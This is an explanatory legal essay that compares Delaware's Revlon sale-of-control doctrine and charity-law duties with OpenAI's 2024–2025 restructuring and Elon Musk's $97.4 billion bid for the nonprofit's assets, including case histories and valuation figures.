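# Revlon duties and the sale of control in OpenAI's restructuring

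## The Revlon rule and when it applies

Under Delaware company law, the board of an ordinary company that sells control must seek the best price reasonably available for its stockholders. Lawyers call this obligation "Revlon duties", after a 1985 fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. Commentators invoked the rule in December 2024, when the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed to give up that control, and again in February 2025, when Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. They were arguing by analogy, and no holding about OpenAI supports the comparison. The situation resembled the Revlon fight in that control was about to change hands and a rival buyer had made an offer. But a nonprofit is a corporation that may not pay profits out to owners and must keep its assets dedicated to the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. Since October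 2025, a public benefit corporation (PBC) has run OpenAI's business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and a stated public benefit.

The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware case law is relevant. Company disputes there go first to the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury, and then on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

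### The fight for Revlon

The prices and dates of the takeover contest come from the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc* (1986). In June 1985 Ronald Perelman, the head of Pantry Pride, suggested a friendly purchase of Revlon at $40 to $50 a share to its chief executive, Michel Bergerac. Bergerac dismissed the figure, and the court thought his strong personal dislike of Perelman may have contributed to the later rebuffs. In August Pantry Pride's board authorised Perelman either to negotiate a deal at $42 to $43 or to make a hostile tender offer at $45, which would go directly to Revlon's stockholders without its board's approval.

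When Revlon's directors met on August 19, their investment bank, Lazard Freres, told them that $45 a share was grossly inadequate. It said a buyer could get $60 to $70 a share by breaking Revlon up and selling the pieces, and that a sale of the whole company would bring a price in the mid-50s. The directors decided to buy back some of Revlon's shares and to adopt a "poison pill", which makes a company very expensive for a buyer the board has not approved. If anyone acquired 20% of the shares without paying at least $65 in cash for all of them, every other stockholder could swap each share for a one-year Revlon note of $65, leaving the buyer with a company deep in debt to its former stockholders.

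Pantry Pride offered $47.50 on August 23. Revlon responded by exchanging new notes and a little preferred stock for 10 million of its own shares. The notes carried covenants, promises that limited Revlon's borrowing and asset sales unless its independent directors agreed otherwise. Pantry Pride bid $42 on September 16, which Lazard considered about equal to the earlier offer in view of the exchange. On September 24 the directors rejected the bid and authorised management to negotiate with other buyers. Pantry Pride raised its bid to $50 three days later and to $53 on October 1.

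The board had by then found a buyer it preferred, the investment firm Forstmann Little, and on October 3 it agreed to sell to Forstmann for $56 a share in cash. Forstmann planned to sell two of Revlon's divisions, and a separate investment group was to buy the cosmetics business for $905 million. The deal also required Revlon to waive the covenants on the new notes. The notes had traded near 100 but fell to 87.50 by October 8. Angry noteholders telephoned the directors, and the press reported threats of lawsuits. Pantry Pride bid $56.25 and announced that it would top any Forstmann offer by a fraction.

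Forstmann, which had seen Revlon financial data that Pantry Pride had not, raised its price to $57.25 on October 12, with conditions:

- an asset lock-up, which let Forstmann buy two Revlon divisions for $525 million, some $100 to $175 million below Lazard's valuation, if another buyer got 40% of the shares;
- a no-shop clause, under which Revlon promised to deal with nobody else;
- a $25 million cancellation fee.

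In return, Forstmann promised to support the value of the notes. The board accepted unanimously. Pantry Pride bid $58 on October 22, and the next day the Court of Chancery blocked the lock-up, the no-shop clause and the fee.

The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed on November 1, 1985 and published its reasons in March 1986. It approved the early defences, finding that the poison pill was a reasonable response to a bid the directors had good grounds to think too low, and that it had helped push Pantry Pride's offer from $42 to $58. The directors' duty changed when they decided to let management negotiate a sale. The court held that their role then shifted from "defenders of the corporate bastion" to "auctioneers charged with getting the best price".

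The Forstmann deal did not satisfy that duty. A lock-up option is lawful when it draws a hesitant bidder into a contest, but Forstmann was already bidding, and its option served to end the contest. Forstmann offered a dollar more than Pantry Pride's $56.25, but the difference was worth less once the court accounted for the delay before Forstmann would pay. In the court's view, the deal mainly benefited the directors, who avoided the suits that noteholders had threatened.

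The court's treatment of those noteholders matters most for any comparison with a charity or a PBC. Directors defending a company may consider the interests of people other than stockholders if stockholders get some related benefit, but they may not do so while an auction is under way. The noteholders' contract allowed for a waiver, and the board owed them nothing beyond its terms.

### What counts as a sale of control

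Terrell (2024), in the practitioner's paper *Revlon in Review*, writes that the duty arises when a company is for sale or when its break-up has become inevitable. "For sale" is the harder condition to apply. Receiving a large offer does not by itself put a company up for sale, and the leading case on this point involved a very large offer.

In March 1989, after years of planning to expand into entertainment, the magazine publisher Time agreed to merge with the film and music company Warner through an exchange of shares. In June, Paramount offered Time's stockholders $175 a share in cash, and Time's stock rose from $126 to $170 in a day. Time's directors refused the offer and restructured the merger as a purchase of Warner, for which Time would borrow $7 to $10 billion. The purchase did not require a vote by Time's stockholders, which the directors had feared losing. Paramount raised its bid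 to $200, and the directors refused again.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Inc.* (1990) upheld the directors' actions. Time's board had not abandoned its strategy or made a break-up inevitable, so it had no duty to auction the company or maximise its short-term value. Nor did it have to negotiate with Paramount. The court still examined whether the recast deal was a reasonable response to the threat the directors perceived, and found that it was. It also agreed with the trial judge that the original merger would not have transferred control of Time to anyone, because control would have remained with a shifting crowd of unconnected stockholders.

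Four years later Paramount was the target. Its board agreed in September 1993 to merge with Viacom, a media company in which Sumner Redstone held about 85% of the voting stock. QVC, a television shopping company, offered more. By November Viacom was bidding $85 a share in cash for a majority of Paramount, and QVC was bidding $90, but Paramount's directors still preferred Viacom. They had given Viacom a no-shop clause, a $100 million termination fee and an option to buy Paramount stock that was worth over $200 million by late October. They argued that Revlon did not apply because nobody planned to break up Paramount.

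The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Paramount Communications Inc. v. QVC Network Inc* (1994), holding that a change of control is enough without a break-up (opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Mergers and Acquisitions*). Public stockholders together held most of Paramount's votes. After the merger, Redstone would be able to elect the directors, sell the assets or force the remaining stockholders out for cash. Buyers pay a control premium, an amount above the ordinary value of the shares, for that power. The public stockholders would have no leverage to demand another premium once control had passed, so the directors had to get the best value they reasonably could in this sale. The no-shop clause did not excuse them, because a contract cannot override directors' duties.

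Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at $50, spread among thousands of small holders. A buyer purchases 60 of every 100 shares at $65. Someone with 100 shares receives $3,900, of which $900 is control premium, and keeps 40 shares in a company that now has a controlling shareholder. Two years later, a second buyer pays $80 a share for the controlling block, while the other shares still trade at $50. The first buyer receives the entire $180 million premium, because the small holders no longer have control to sell. If the board had accepted $55 in the first sale, the holder of 100 shares would have received $600 less, with no later chance to recover the money.

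*QVC* and *Time* are consistent if the question is who holds control before and after the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Lyondell Chemical Co. v. Ryan* (2009), a case about the sale of a chemicals company, that an offer alone does not trigger Revlon duties. Law Journal Newsletters' *DE Supreme Court Reverses In Lyondell* (2009) reported that the duty begins only when the company embarks on a transaction, not just because it is "in play." A board may even decide not to respond to an approach, according to Perkins Coie's summary, *Lyondell Chemical Corp. v. Ryan*.

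### What directors must do, and how strictly a court looks

The term "Revlon duties" can refer to a standard of conduct, which is what the law expects directors to do, or a standard of review, which is how strictly a court examines what they did.

Directors always owe the company and its stockholders duties of care and loyalty. Revlon gives these duties a single aim. Directors must take "reasonable steps" towards the best price available, according to Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), and an earlier version of the law firm's guide notes that Revlon creates no new type of fiduciary duty. The highest bid does not automatically win, because under QVC directors may also weigh a bidder's financing, the risk that the deal will never close and the value of any stock on offer, as long as they do so to judge which deal is worth most to stockholders.

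Courts ordinarily defer to directors under the business judgment rule, which presumes that they acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. In a sale of control, courts instead apply enhanced scrutiny. The directors must prove that their process and information were adequate and that their decision was reasonable in the circumstances. However, the QVC court required only "a reasonable decision, not a perfect decision", and said that judges should not overturn a choice among several reasonable alternatives.

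*Lyondell Chemical Co. v. Ryan* (2009) shows how much room directors have in deciding how to sell a company. The trial court had faulted Lyondell's directors for selling quickly and for failing to negotiate better terms or look for other deals, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. The period that counted was the week in which the directors considered the offer from the buyer, Basell, and the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2009) noted that the court was inclined to think one week's work sufficient. Directors have one duty, to get the best price, and no court can prescribe exactly how they must do it, though an auction is one way. The case is a limited guide because the claim was that the directors had acted in bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

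Selling a company's assets instead of its shares does not avoid Revlon scrutiny. In the 2025 Dura Medic case, a co-founder of a medical device company challenged the sale of its assets by the private equity firm that controlled it. The co-founder argued for entire fairness, the strictest standard, under which defendants must usually prove both fair dealing and a fair price, while the defendants argued for the business judgment rule. *Delaware Court of Chancery Confirms That Asset Sales Can Trigger Revlon Review* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025) reports that the court applied enhanced scrutiny, an intermediate standard, because the sale was a "final-stage transaction", meaning it effectively ended the stockholders' investment. The board's minutes showed little real involvement and it had hired no outside advisers, but the sale survived because the parties had bargained at arm's length and the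 only other workable proposal was worse. The holding matters for OpenAI because Musk's offer was also for assets.

When an ordinary company is sold, the standard of conduct for directors and the standard courts use to review their decisions both focus on price. The two can differ in a public benefit corporation (PBC), because the statute requires directors to balance other interests too, while a court must still decide how closely to review their decisions. A Delaware court addressed this problem in a July 2026 ruling.

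### An owner who will not sell

Unlike Revlon and Paramount, OpenAI's company had a controlling owner, the nonprofit, and Delaware law gives such an owner a good deal of freedom. In *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987), a minority stockholder complained that the majority owner had bought out the minority without trying to sell the whole company to an outsider. The Delaware Supreme Court held that even a majority stockholder has no duty to sell its shares merely because a sale would profit the minority.

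In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), the Court of Chancery considered the same idea in a case involving a higher outside bid. The Carroll family controlled Katy Industries and had proposed to buy out the other stockholders. An outside group then offered more, and some minority stockholders wanted the board to grant it an option on new shares, which would have diluted the family's control and allowed the group's bid to succeed. Chancellor William Allen refused to order the board to do so. He reasoned that the two prices were not comparable, because the outside group was bidding for control and the family already had it. A board might be justified in diluting a controlling stockholder to protect the minority from abuse, but it had no duty to do so just to obtain a control premium when the family was unwilling to sell.

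The owner's freedom to refuse a sale does not excuse the directors from their duties once the owner decides to sell. In *McMullin v. Beran* (2000), a stockholder challenged the sale of a chemicals company that was 80% owned by the oil company ARCO. The stockholder argued that the directors could not leave the decision to ARCO simply because no deal could pass without it. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to go forward.

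Bershad and Mendel suggest that an outsider could not force OpenAI into a sale by offering enough money. But the cases are an imperfect fit, because Curtiss-Wright and the Carrolls owned their shares for their own benefit and were free to refuse any offer. The directors of a charity hold control for a charitable purpose, and whether they may refuse or accept an offer depends on what that purpose requires.

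## The different duty of a charity's board

The OpenAI nonprofit's certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The certificate allows the nonprofit to conduct and fund AI research in pursuit of that mission, but it does not make building AGI, or earning money from it, a purpose in itself.

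### What the nonprofit held and what it would have given up

At first the nonprofit ran on donations. In the blog post announcing its restructuring plan, OpenAI (2024) wrote that by 2019 its leaders expected AGI to cost on the order of $10 billion. To bring in investors, they set up a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns, and OpenAI capped those returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own everything above that.

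OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described other safeguards to Congress in 2023. Most of the nonprofit's directors would be independent and hold no equity, and the nonprofit would govern any AGI. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, lists these promises and asks what would happen to them.

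Under the December 2024 plan, the for-profit company would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and would run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI predicted that the nonprofit would be among the best-funded in history.

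### Where the Revlon analogy fits

No court applied *Revlon* to this plan, so each part of the comparison has to be judged separately. One part that carries over is the reasoning in *QVC* that stockholders can collect a premium for control only once. After the exchange, the nonprofit would have held a minority of the PBC's shares and could never again have sold control of the company. Yet OpenAI described the shares as a replacement for the nonprofit's existing economic interest. *Not for Private Gain* objected that OpenAI had put no value on control.

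Revlon's concern with directors' conflicts of interest also applies to a charity's board. Revlon's directors had favoured the buyer who would spare them lawsuits. At OpenAI, any shares the nonprofit failed to get would have left more of the company for investors and employees. In April 2025, the signatories were still asking whether any of the nonprofit's directors would receive equity in the PBC. Altman had denied reports that he would get 7%.

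The charity must also receive full payment for what it gives up. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA School of Law write in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) that the nonprofit must get fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. They think that price must cover the loss of control and a share of the enormous value OpenAI expects to create.

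### Where it fails

Stockholders who receive a good price have got what they wanted from their shares and may spend the money as they like. A charity with a specific purpose benefits from a sale only if the money serves that purpose better than the asset did.

In Revlon, the court forbade the directors to look after the noteholders once the auction had begun. A charity's directors, by contrast, must look after people who are not parties to the sale, and may turn down the highest bid to do so. In Business Standard, the law professor Robert Bartlett said of OpenAI's board, "Their fiduciary obligation is to the charitable mission." Fortune (2025) reported that the board had no duty to take the best price. That is correct, but the directors still may not accept an unfair price.

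Enforcement also differs. Stockholders and rival bidders can bring a Revlon claim, whereas in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court case about a family foundation, the attorney general complained that this left beneficiaries to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that the law gave him that job, and that if he did not challenge a deal in which directors had a personal interest, he would in effect ratify it for the beneficiaries.

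Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that she disclosed it that December in a brief to the federal court in California where Musk was suing OpenAI. Chan Loui and Horwitz write that Jennings thought the parties had paid too little attention to the public's interest, and that she undertook to protect OpenAI's mission. If the nonprofit's directors had a personal interest in the deal, she could ask a court to apply entire fairness, the strictest standard of review, which the court in *Oberly* had applied to a charity.

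### How Delaware judges a charity's deal

The foundation in *Oberly* owned 15% of Alleghany, a holding company, and those shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets. A federal tax rule gave it until 1986 to cut the stake to 2%. In 1985 it swapped about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany held. Fred Kirby chaired Alleghany and led the foundation's board, and all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock. The foundation's lawyer bargained for a premium over the market price while Alleghany's bank demanded a discount, and after several weeks they settled on the market price. The foundation had not looked for another buyer or paid a bank for an opinion on the terms.

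The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which all but bans trustees from deals they have an interest in. The court refused, reasoning that a founder who endows a corporation has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law. But it held that people who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that plainly threatens those goals or puts the assets at risk is *ultra vires* (outside the corporation's powers).

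Approval by independent directors would have shifted the burden of proof from the foundation's board, which would otherwise have had to prove entire fairness, to the attorney general. The court said it would examine such approval more closely in a charity than in an ordinary company. Independent directors' approval does not make a deal valid if it clearly threatens the charitable purpose.

The foundation's directors passed the test. The court excused them from canvassing the market because any other way of selling would have brought less than the market price. It relied on *Barkan v. Amsted* (1989), a buyout case in the Revlon line, which allows directors with reliable evidence of value to skip that step. To that extent, Delaware's judges have applied reasoning about company sales to a charity. But in the same opinion they refused to apply takeover precedents to the Kirby siblings' dispute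 over who would run the foundation, calling it "in no way comparable to a takeover scenario".

The court valued the shares by their worth to the foundation, not to Alleghany. The foundation therefore had no claim to part of the $26 million that Alleghany saved in tax, and any price above the foundation's next best alternative was fair. OpenAI's directors could have cited that rule, but the facts would have helped them less. The foundation had to sell by a deadline and did not control Alleghany, and the court noted that a controlling block of shares commands a premium. The court also saw the swap as one portfolio for another, which left the foundation investing money and giving away the proceeds as before, whereas the OpenAI nonprofit would have exchanged control of an AI developer for a portfolio.

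### When a charity may change its purpose

A fair price would not have been enough, because the plan also changed what the nonprofit's money was for. A charity needs a court's approval to use assets it already holds for a new purpose, and the attorney general takes part in the case. According to Chan Loui, the court may approve the change if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful to carry out. She explained in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* that "wasteful" means the charity has more assets than the purpose needs. Even then, the new purpose must be reasonably close to the old one, a rule known as *cy pres*.

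OpenAI's purpose was lawful and possible, and OpenAI could hardly claim to have too much capital while it was asking for more. The remaining ground was impracticability, which courts rarely find. Chan Loui expected OpenAI to argue that investors would not pay for AGI while the nonprofit stayed in control. She thinks this argument confuses building AGI first with making sure that it benefits people. Even if a court had accepted the argument, it would still have had to ask how health care and education relate to AGI.

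According to Chan Loui, OpenAI appeared to argue instead that only the nonprofit's activities would change, because it would still use its share of the profits to benefit humanity. She thinks that argument could work for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one with such a specific purpose. She is probably right about health care. But OpenAI has a better argument than she allows, because the certificate permits the nonprofit to fund research as well as conduct it, and the passages she quotes do not mention controlling a company. A grant-maker devoted to AI safety might fit those terms. Chan Loui and Horwitz nearly concede this in Bloomberg Law. They accept that the nonprofit need not remain the parent company if it receives full value, has an independent board and monitors AI companies, including OpenAI.

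The Supreme Court, New York County, which is a trial court despite its name, stopped a sale because of a charity's purpose. The Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell its three buildings, substantially all it owned, to Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and a second buyer. New York law required that the terms be fair and reasonable and that the sale promote the hospital's purposes, as the court stated at the start of *Matter of Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999). Justice Bernard Fried heard evidence for thirteen days and refused permission, as he recalled in the same court's *64th Associates, L.L.C. v. Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hospital* (2006).

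*The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties in the Context of Evaluating Strategic Alternatives* (Becker's ASC) describes the board's failure as one of "obedience", the duty to stay faithful to a charity's purposes. Fried did not fault the board for missing the highest bidder. About half a dozen other parties were interested in taking over the hospital or merging with it, and Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000) reported that the board now had to consider every offer and choose the one that best suited the mission. The judges in *Revlon* had also blocked a board's preferred deal, but to get a higher price. Fried's ruling does not bind a Delaware court, and it rests on a statute that made promoting the charity's purpose a condition of the sale.

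### Whether control should be for sale at any price

Michael Dorff, a corporate law professor at UCLA, believes that the nonprofit would not have to sell even when Revlon would bind a company. He explains in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* that the nonprofit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose, and he doubts that any sum would let it do its job without control. He also sees no reliable way to put a price on control, which he said in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* could be worth "almost infinite amounts of money" if AGI is five years away.

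Dorff acknowledges that nobody has tested the point in court. His view fits Delaware law, which lets controlling owners refuse a sale, but it is weakest where a board has already decided to give up control, as OpenAI's board had announced it would. Chan Loui thinks such a board must at least examine a rival offer and have reasons for rejecting it.

*Not for Private Gain*, which Dorff signed, goes further and argues that the nonprofit should not sell control at all. Two other signatories came from Encode, an AI advocacy group that had already tried to oppose the plan in Musk's lawsuit with its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024). The signatories accept that money can buy some influence over AI, but say that no sum could now buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They compare the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project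 in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also warn that the public would lose its enforcer, because attorneys general can hold a charity's directors to its mission, while only stockholders could sue a PBC's directors over how they balanced the mission against profit.

The signatories cite as precedent a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court found that even a control premium would not make up for the loss. The precedent is weaker than it looks because it involved a trust, and the *Oberly* court refused to hold Delaware's charitable corporations to trust law.

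The argument also assumes that the nonprofit was using its control to protect the mission. The signatories themselves accuse OpenAI of rushing safety tests and breaking a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team while the nonprofit was in charge. They answer that the attorneys general should enforce the commitment instead of letting OpenAI drop it.

A board that refuses to sell control to a commercial buyer need not keep it forever. In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it. In that situation, a board could have good reason to hand over control for no money.

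In November 2023, around the time they dismissed Altman, OpenAI's directors approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a competitor, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined both proposals, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023). The episode only loosely illustrates putting mission before price, because Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* describes the merger as part of an effort to recruit Amodei. Ilya Sutskever testified that his fellow director Helen Toner had suggested the merger, but Marketing AI Institute reported that she disputed his account.

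OpenAI's reply to its critics is that it needs to raise capital. It wrote in December 2024 that large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that at that scale its investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In an April 2025 court filing, quoted in the open letter, OpenAI added that its competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and recruits. The argument has some force even when judged by the charity's purpose, since controlling a company that has fallen far behind would give the nonprofit little influence over how AGI turns out. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) also denied that it had breached any charitable trust.

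OpenAI's April 2025 funding round suggests that investors disliked the old structure. Chan Loui notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion but risked having to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. Dorff, however, doubted that capping returns at 100 times their investment could deter investors. OpenAI's case is weaker on why investors' objections to the caps meant that the nonprofit had to give up control. Investors could object to limits on their profits without needing a change of control, and the signatories complained that OpenAI had never explained the connection. The October 2025 recapitalization gave investors ordinary shares and left the nonprofit in control.

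## Musk's $97.4 billion offer and the price of control

Musk's side asked for an auction before it made an offer. On January 7, 2025, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the plan OpenAI had published in December 2024. Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025) reported that he wanted competitive bidding for a major stake in the business to establish the fair market value of the charity's assets. According to a Financial Times article republished by the NZ Herald, he suggested that only an auction would get the nonprofit the maximum value and satisfy its duties.

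The request resembled Revlon but went further in one way, because Revlon lets a board sell without an auction if it has other reliable evidence of value. Toberoff also appealed to the public's interest in a charity's assets, not to the rights of stockholders. The consumer group Public Citizen had already demanded that any for-profit company taking control of OpenAI pay a premium to an entirely separate nonprofit (The Markup, 2025). The precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

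### The terms of the offer

No auction took place. On February 10, Toberoff (2025) sent the nonprofit's directors a letter of intent on behalf of Musk's AI company, xAI, and a group of investors: Baron Capital, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management, Eight Partners VC and others he did not name. They proposed to buy "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc. for about $97.375 billion and expected to pay entirely in cash. The assets included control of the for-profit company and the right to profits above the investors' caps. In *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025), Jill Horwitz explained that nobody could buy the charity itself, but a charity may sell what it owns.

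Signing the letter would not have committed either side to a sale. The buyers could still examine the finances of the nonprofit and its companies, and then change the price or withdraw. They said closing would not depend on borrowed money, but did not show where the cash would come from. The offer would lapse on May 10, 2025, or earlier if the board rejected it in writing.

The letter omits some well-known features of the bid. The promise to match any higher offer came from Toberoff's remarks to The Wall Street Journal, according to Capacity Media's *Musk's $97.4bn bid to buy OpenAI falls short*. Two days later, Musk said in a court filing that he would drop the bid if the board agreed to "take the 'for sale' sign off its assets by halting its conversion", according to AFP's *Musk to pull OpenAI bid if it stays non-profit* (2025). Musk also said he hoped to make OpenAI an open-source, safety-focused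 organisation again, but the letter contains no undertaking about openness or safety.

### The board's refusal

Altman replied on X the same day with "no thank you" and an offer to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, O'Brien (2025) reported in *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that his reply was a slip, because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which is supposed to act independently of the company Altman runs. Musk's lawyers soon complained to the court that Altman had rejected the offer before the board had seen it, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk's $97 billion offer for OpenAI's assets lands in Oakland*.

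OpenAI (2025) described a more formal process in a court filing that April. The directors met to discuss the letter, commissioned legal and financial analyses, and heard from senior employees. They unanimously rejected the offer on February 14, four days after Toberoff sent it.

The chairman, Bret Taylor, announced that "OpenAI is not for sale". The board's lawyer, Andrew Nussbaum, had already said that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission, and that it was not up to a competitor to decide what served that mission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Board Rejects $97.4 Billion Musk Bid to Take Company* reports both statements, along with Toberoff's reply that the directors were obviously selling control, and were "selling it to themselves at a fraction of what Musk has offered".

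Toberoff had identified the weakness in Taylor's statement. The nonprofit would have lost control under either Musk's offer or OpenAI's own restructuring plan, although OpenAI insisted that the nonprofit would survive and was therefore not being converted into a company.

OpenAI has a better answer under a strict reading of Revlon. A sale of control requires a person or group to acquire it, and OpenAI had not named anyone who would control the new PBC. In *Time*, the court found no sale where control would stay with a changing body of dispersed stockholders. But Time's stockholders were already dispersed before the merger, whereas the nonprofit would have lost control that it held.

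The board had a stronger argument when it appealed to the mission. Its own plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, so it could hardly object to a sale to Musk on that basis, but it could object to the buyers, who included a direct competitor and had made no binding promise about how they would develop AGI. The board had to weigh that objection against $97.4 billion in cash, all of which the nonprofit would have had to spend on its purpose. A reasonable board could have preferred less money and a different controller, but it would have needed to explain the choice to the attorneys general.

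Musk was suing to stop the charity's assets from passing into private hands while offering to buy them, and OpenAI pointed out this inconsistency to the judge. His lawyers answered that the offer would matter only if she let the conversion go ahead.

### What the experts thought the board owed

Four experts commented on the bid that week, and none of them based their views on Revlon. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, took the position furthest from it. He told Bloomberg that the board was "on perfectly solid footing to say no", but that it could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets. Under Revlon, an ordinary board that had decided to sell control would have needed a reason related to value to reject the higher bid.

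Chan Loui's position was the closest to Revlon. She thought OpenAI had opened the market by announcing that it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest, so the board had to consider unsolicited bids. Revlon duties similarly begin when a board decides to sell. But she did not think the board had to accept the best price. She thought it should weigh the money, the effect on the charitable purpose and whether Musk's offer was credible. She also wanted to know whom he would appoint if he sought seats on the nonprofit's board.

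Duo Discover's *How Musk's $97.4B Bid Could Disrupt OpenAI's Shift to a For-Profit Model* includes comments from Stephen Diamond, a corporate governance lawyer who has represented Musk's opponents at Tesla. Diamond thought the board had to take the bid seriously because it must not let the nonprofit sell itself for too little. That obligation resembles a Revlon duty, but it comes from a charity's duty to get fair value.

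Samuel Brunson of Loyola University Chicago treated Musk's bid as evidence of a fair price. If the bid was legitimate and Musk could probably raise the money, he said in a New York Times article, it "starts to look like the fair price of the assets" (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *What's behind Elon Musk's hostile bid for control of OpenAI*). That implies nothing about whether the board had to sell. *Musk's Bid for OpenAI* (Del Grosso, 2025) also treats the price a nonprofit must get as a separate question from whether it must sell.

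Brunson's condition matters because there was little evidence that the bidders had the money. The New York Times reported that xAI was worth at most $40 billion and that much of Musk's wealth was in Tesla stock. OpenAI told the court that none of the investors had examined the business. It also said that one of them, Ron Baron, had told CNBC that he had committed only $5 million, about 1/20,000 of the price, and had suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. Musk had also discussed financing with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025). Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, Musk's opponent in a lawsuit, but the offer is still weak evidence of fair market value because nobody has shown that the bidders could pay it.

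### What the nonprofit's interest was worth

Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. By February 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank was negotiating to invest $40 billion, at a valuation that some reports gave as $260 billion and others as $300 billion. The lower figure probably excludes the $40 billion. Musk's offer was 62% of $157 billion, 37% of $260 billion and 32% of $300 billion.

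The valuations covered the whole for-profit company, but the nonprofit's share of the profits began only above the caps, so those percentages do not measure what fraction of the company Musk would have owned.

Musk offered roughly two and a half to three times what OpenAI reportedly had in mind for the nonprofit. According to Obsolete, reports in October 2024 had the nonprofit receiving at least 25% of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion, and a report in January put its payment at around $30 billion. Chan Loui had heard $30 to $40 billion. Even without Musk's bid, these figures already looked out of date, since 25% of a $300 billion company would be worth $75 billion.

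Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, estimated the price of control alone. He wrote that control premiums are typically 20 to 30% of a company's value but can reach 70%. He applied 20% and 70% to $300 billion and got a range of $60 billion to $210 billion.

This method gives an order of magnitude at best. A control premium is a percentage of the market price of the shares a buyer acquires, so it is the same percentage of the company's value only if the buyer acquires every share. A buyer who pays $65 each for 60% of a company's $50 shares pays a 30% premium on those shares, but that premium is only 18% of the company's value. The nonprofit had control without a matching block of shares, so premiums in ordinary takeovers don't directly show what its control was worth.

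The estimate also depends heavily on the valuation. At $157 billion, a premium of 20 to 30% comes to $31 to $47 billion, about what OpenAI was reportedly planning to pay for everything. The investors discussing a $300 billion valuation expected the restructuring to go ahead, so their price may already have included some of the value of ending the nonprofit's control. These problems do not show that Lovely's range is too high, and if AGI is close, even $210 billion could be too low.

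In the October 2025 recapitalization, the nonprofit received about 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The main figures measure different things:

| Figure | Source | Form of payment | What happens to the nonprofit's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30–40 billion | Reported plans, October 2024 to January 2025 | Shares | Given up |
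| $97.4 billion | Musk's offer, February 2025 | Cash | Sold |
| $60–210 billion | Lovely's estimate, February 2025 | None | Priced on its own |
| $130 billion | Recapitalization, October 2025 | Shares, plus a warrant not included in the figure | Kept |

The nonprofit's final 26% stake appears to be worth a third more than Musk offered. But the nonprofit could have spent Musk's cash at once, whereas it would have to sell shares to raise money for grants. The stake is also worth more partly because the company's value had risen to about $500 billion. At a value of $300 billion, it would have been worth $78 billion, less than the offer. But Musk's price included control, which the nonprofit still has.

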